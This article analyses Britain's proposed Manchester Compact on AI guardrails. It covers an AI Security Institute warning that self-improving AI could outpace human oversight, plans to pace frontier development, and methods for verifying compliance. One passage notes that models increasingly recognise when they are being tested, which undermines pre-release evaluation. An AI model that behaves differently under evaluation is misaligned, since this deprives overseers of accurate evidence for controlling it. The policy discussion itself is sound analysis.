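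In September, Burnham had already offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its ties with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). His team was still working on the guardrails the weekend before the hearing, according to a Politico analysis carried by the Greek site enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier had convinced him that the matter was serious. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on AI, thought the four principles needed a lot more work. A Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20.

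| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before 14 December 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion |
| 14–15 December 2026 | Miami summit, where Britain takes over the G20 presidency and raises the guardrails in private talks |
| December 2026 or January 2027, then March 2027 | Leaders' negotiators usually decide what the summit will try to agree |
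| 27–28 November 2027 | Leaders meet in Manchester, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) |

This is slow by Burnham's own standard, since he told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The order makes some sense because Britain has few frontier developers to regulate, but Burnham will be asking other governments for commitments that his own has not put into law.

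### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham based his warning on a letter dated 29 November from the directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which has brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They found serious limitations in current safety techniques and "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They concluded that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but the directors were still "highly uncertain".

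The institute is well placed to judge because it has tested frontier models since November 2023, as AISI's trends report describes. The UN's scientific panel reached a similar view of how far measurement lags behind what AI models can do. But the letter is not a neutral survey. Politico's source said Burnham had asked for the institute's strongest concerns in time for his hearing. The institute also benefits when ministers worry about AI. Its warning deserves attention mainly because it agrees with what the developers report.

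### Proposals to pace development

The compact is one of several recent proposals about the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that it could be slowed if the need arose.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises these three requirements. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model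 to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the third proposal, a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders had endorsed within days, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing before release and raise the possibility of a UN institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. They do not explicitly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted.

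| Proposal | What states would do | What companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | The United States supports international work on pacing tools | Nothing yet |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore a UN institution | Test models before release and give independent evaluators access |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The United States passes a law and can block risky training | Assess risks, accept outside tests and resident evaluators, wait before using new models to build others |
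| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Agree on the guardrails, with details still open | Disclose risks, report incidents, accept independent checks |

Waiting shortens a developer's lead. If an American company lost a full 90 days and its Chinese rivals lost none, a lead of four to seven months would shrink by two-fifths to three-quarters. The actual loss would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models while they waited, but it would recur with each much stronger model.

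Anthropic has chosen a much shorter wait for itself, holding back new advanced models for 14 days before using them to build successors. Amodei has said the period may grow, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reported. Reuters, cited by Ta Nea, attributed the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to 90 to pressure from investors who want profitable new models. This pressure apparently makes it difficult for even the company that argues hardest for pacing to do it alone.

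Some opponents think these plans go too far. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit, since a large company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would affect companies like Anthropic first.

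Campaigners think governments are moving too slowly. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, responded to the Call for Control by urging pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three other groups urged governments to limit self-improvement.

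Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who wants people to stay in control of AI, thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress. He does not know a good way to set or enforce one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*.

### Definitions and checks

The compact would need to define recursive self-improvement before it could bind competitors. A broad definition covers any AI system that helps to design, train or improve a more capable one. Leading developers already work this way, so a limit based on this definition would apply to all of them. The British government's narrower definition, which covers only improvement with little or no human involvement, might not apply to any developer until it was too late to act. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from the dangerous kind and which arrangements need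 stronger safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, has called for reports to the government on how much of the research process companies have automated. Such reports would give negotiators a measure of automation, and they could set a threshold later.

Governments would then need to check that others were keeping the agreement. Outside testing is the most developed method. The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, wants independent evaluators to have access to models before release, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). But models increasingly recognise tests, and a pre-release test comes too late if the danger arises during the developer's internal use. Anyone can test China's open-weight models once they are public, but by then the developer cannot recall them.

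Evaluators who work inside a company could see more. OpenAI has agreed to some form of this, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Separately, companies that signed an AI accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting that set these dates. Auditors may well find problems, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an auditor paid by an American company. Some governments also lack the staff to check the results. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

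Computing power offers a check that depends less on a company's honesty. Robert Trager, an Oxford scholar of AI governance, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that an international body collect data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers (Trager, 2026). Suppliers know who uses their chips and roughly how much, so their records could reveal a large undeclared training run. But some developers own their data centres, and Chinese suppliers would have to give their records to a foreign body. The records would show how much computing a company did, but not whether people or AI agents directed it. They could therefore help verify a limit on the size of training runs, but not a limit on self-improvement by itself. No international body collects such data yet.

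Governments could also measure AI progress itself. OpenAI has published a record of how well its base models predict text and suggested using it as a metric for pacing. However, it calculated the figures on its own code, so a rival government could not reproduce them without access to both the code and the models.

Trager's proposal mostly avoids these problems by checking governments instead of laboratories. The body would check whether a country's laws require incident reports, outside evaluation and close supervision of self-improving AI. It could do much of this by reading published laws, without sending inspectors to California or Shenzhen. But a state can pass a strict law and enforce it loosely, particularly if it thinks its rival is doing the same.

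### What Washington, Beijing and the rest of the G20 want

No G20 government appears to have formally accepted or rejected the compact. The United States has come closest to refusing in advance. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Later that month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

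American policy still leaves Britain some room. The administration wants other countries to follow its lead on AI and is divided (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). OpenAI has asked the government to lead global standards for frontier and self-improving AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). If the compact borrowed the audits and internal controls from the White House accord and created no new institution, Trump could present it as an American success.

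China would probably object for different reasons. It prefers the UN and its own new organisation, WAICO, and would be wary of monitoring that relied on data from American cloud companies, or of a speed limit that froze the American lead. Its best reason to join would be that the limits also applied to American developers. Metreweli wants to include China and thinks its government has a valuable say in managing AI, although she regards Beijing as a security threat.

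The middle powers are more willing. Leaders from Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the EU, all G20 members, backed the Call for Control, though Britain and France had not signed by late September. Politico reported that Mark Carney of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France were among those who persuaded Burnham to take AI seriously. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them.

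Company support is easy to find but involves little commitment. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles for AI, which are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### One thin text or a strict club

The G20 has often produced agreements that all its members can sign. On 2 September its ministers issued the *AI Prosperity Compact*, which opens by promising productivity, competitiveness and a revival of factories (G20 Research Group, 2026). China and the United States both joined a consensus statement on new technologies that day, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) found that nine years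 of G20 documents took a consistently cooperative approach to AI but left economic power largely unexamined. If the Manchester Compact follows this pattern, all the members could sign it within a year without having to change their policies.

A stricter agreement would probably start with fewer countries. Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It began with 16 members and now has 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks then avoid doing business there. Fortune (2026) published a similar argument that finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world.

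In Trager's version, members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. Such a club would have some leverage even over the United States. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply chip materials. Together they could hurt the American industry by withholding these products.

It is hard to imagine them doing so, because they would lose sales and several rely on American military protection. The Task Force has such influence partly because banks need access to dollars, and the United States is a member. A club that had to threaten Washington would be much weaker. It would work better against smaller countries that want chips, but those countries are not leading the race.

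According to Politico, British officials seem to favour starting with technical standards that companies would largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement would follow, though the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, expects full standards to take years. The first stage is still worth having, because a tested method for measuring loss of control would be useful in any later treaty, including one between Washington and Beijing alone. But if companies supervise themselves, the standards would not stop a government or company determined to race.

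### The four questions

These answers are forecasts, since the compact has no text.

The United States and China will probably both sign something in Manchester if it is voluntary and creates no new institution. Neither seems likely to accept binding limits by November 2027, although a serious accident could change that quickly.

The compact may address the pace of development, which most of the frameworks do not, but only if the standards define self-improvement and set a threshold for it. It is unlikely to cover chips or military use.

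Any early change in conduct will probably come from companies, as more of them admit outside evaluators, but the compact will not be the cause of all of it. Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model on the day of Burnham's hearing, too soon for his proposal to have caused it. A government that required testing before release and cited the compact as its reason would be stronger evidence of the compact's influence.

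Competition will probably weaken the compact before anyone signs it. Burnham has already promised Trump a measured approach, and his officials plan to avoid any substantial move in Miami. Britain also stands to gain if the world adopts its institute's methods, though that would be a mild way of using the compact for national advantage.
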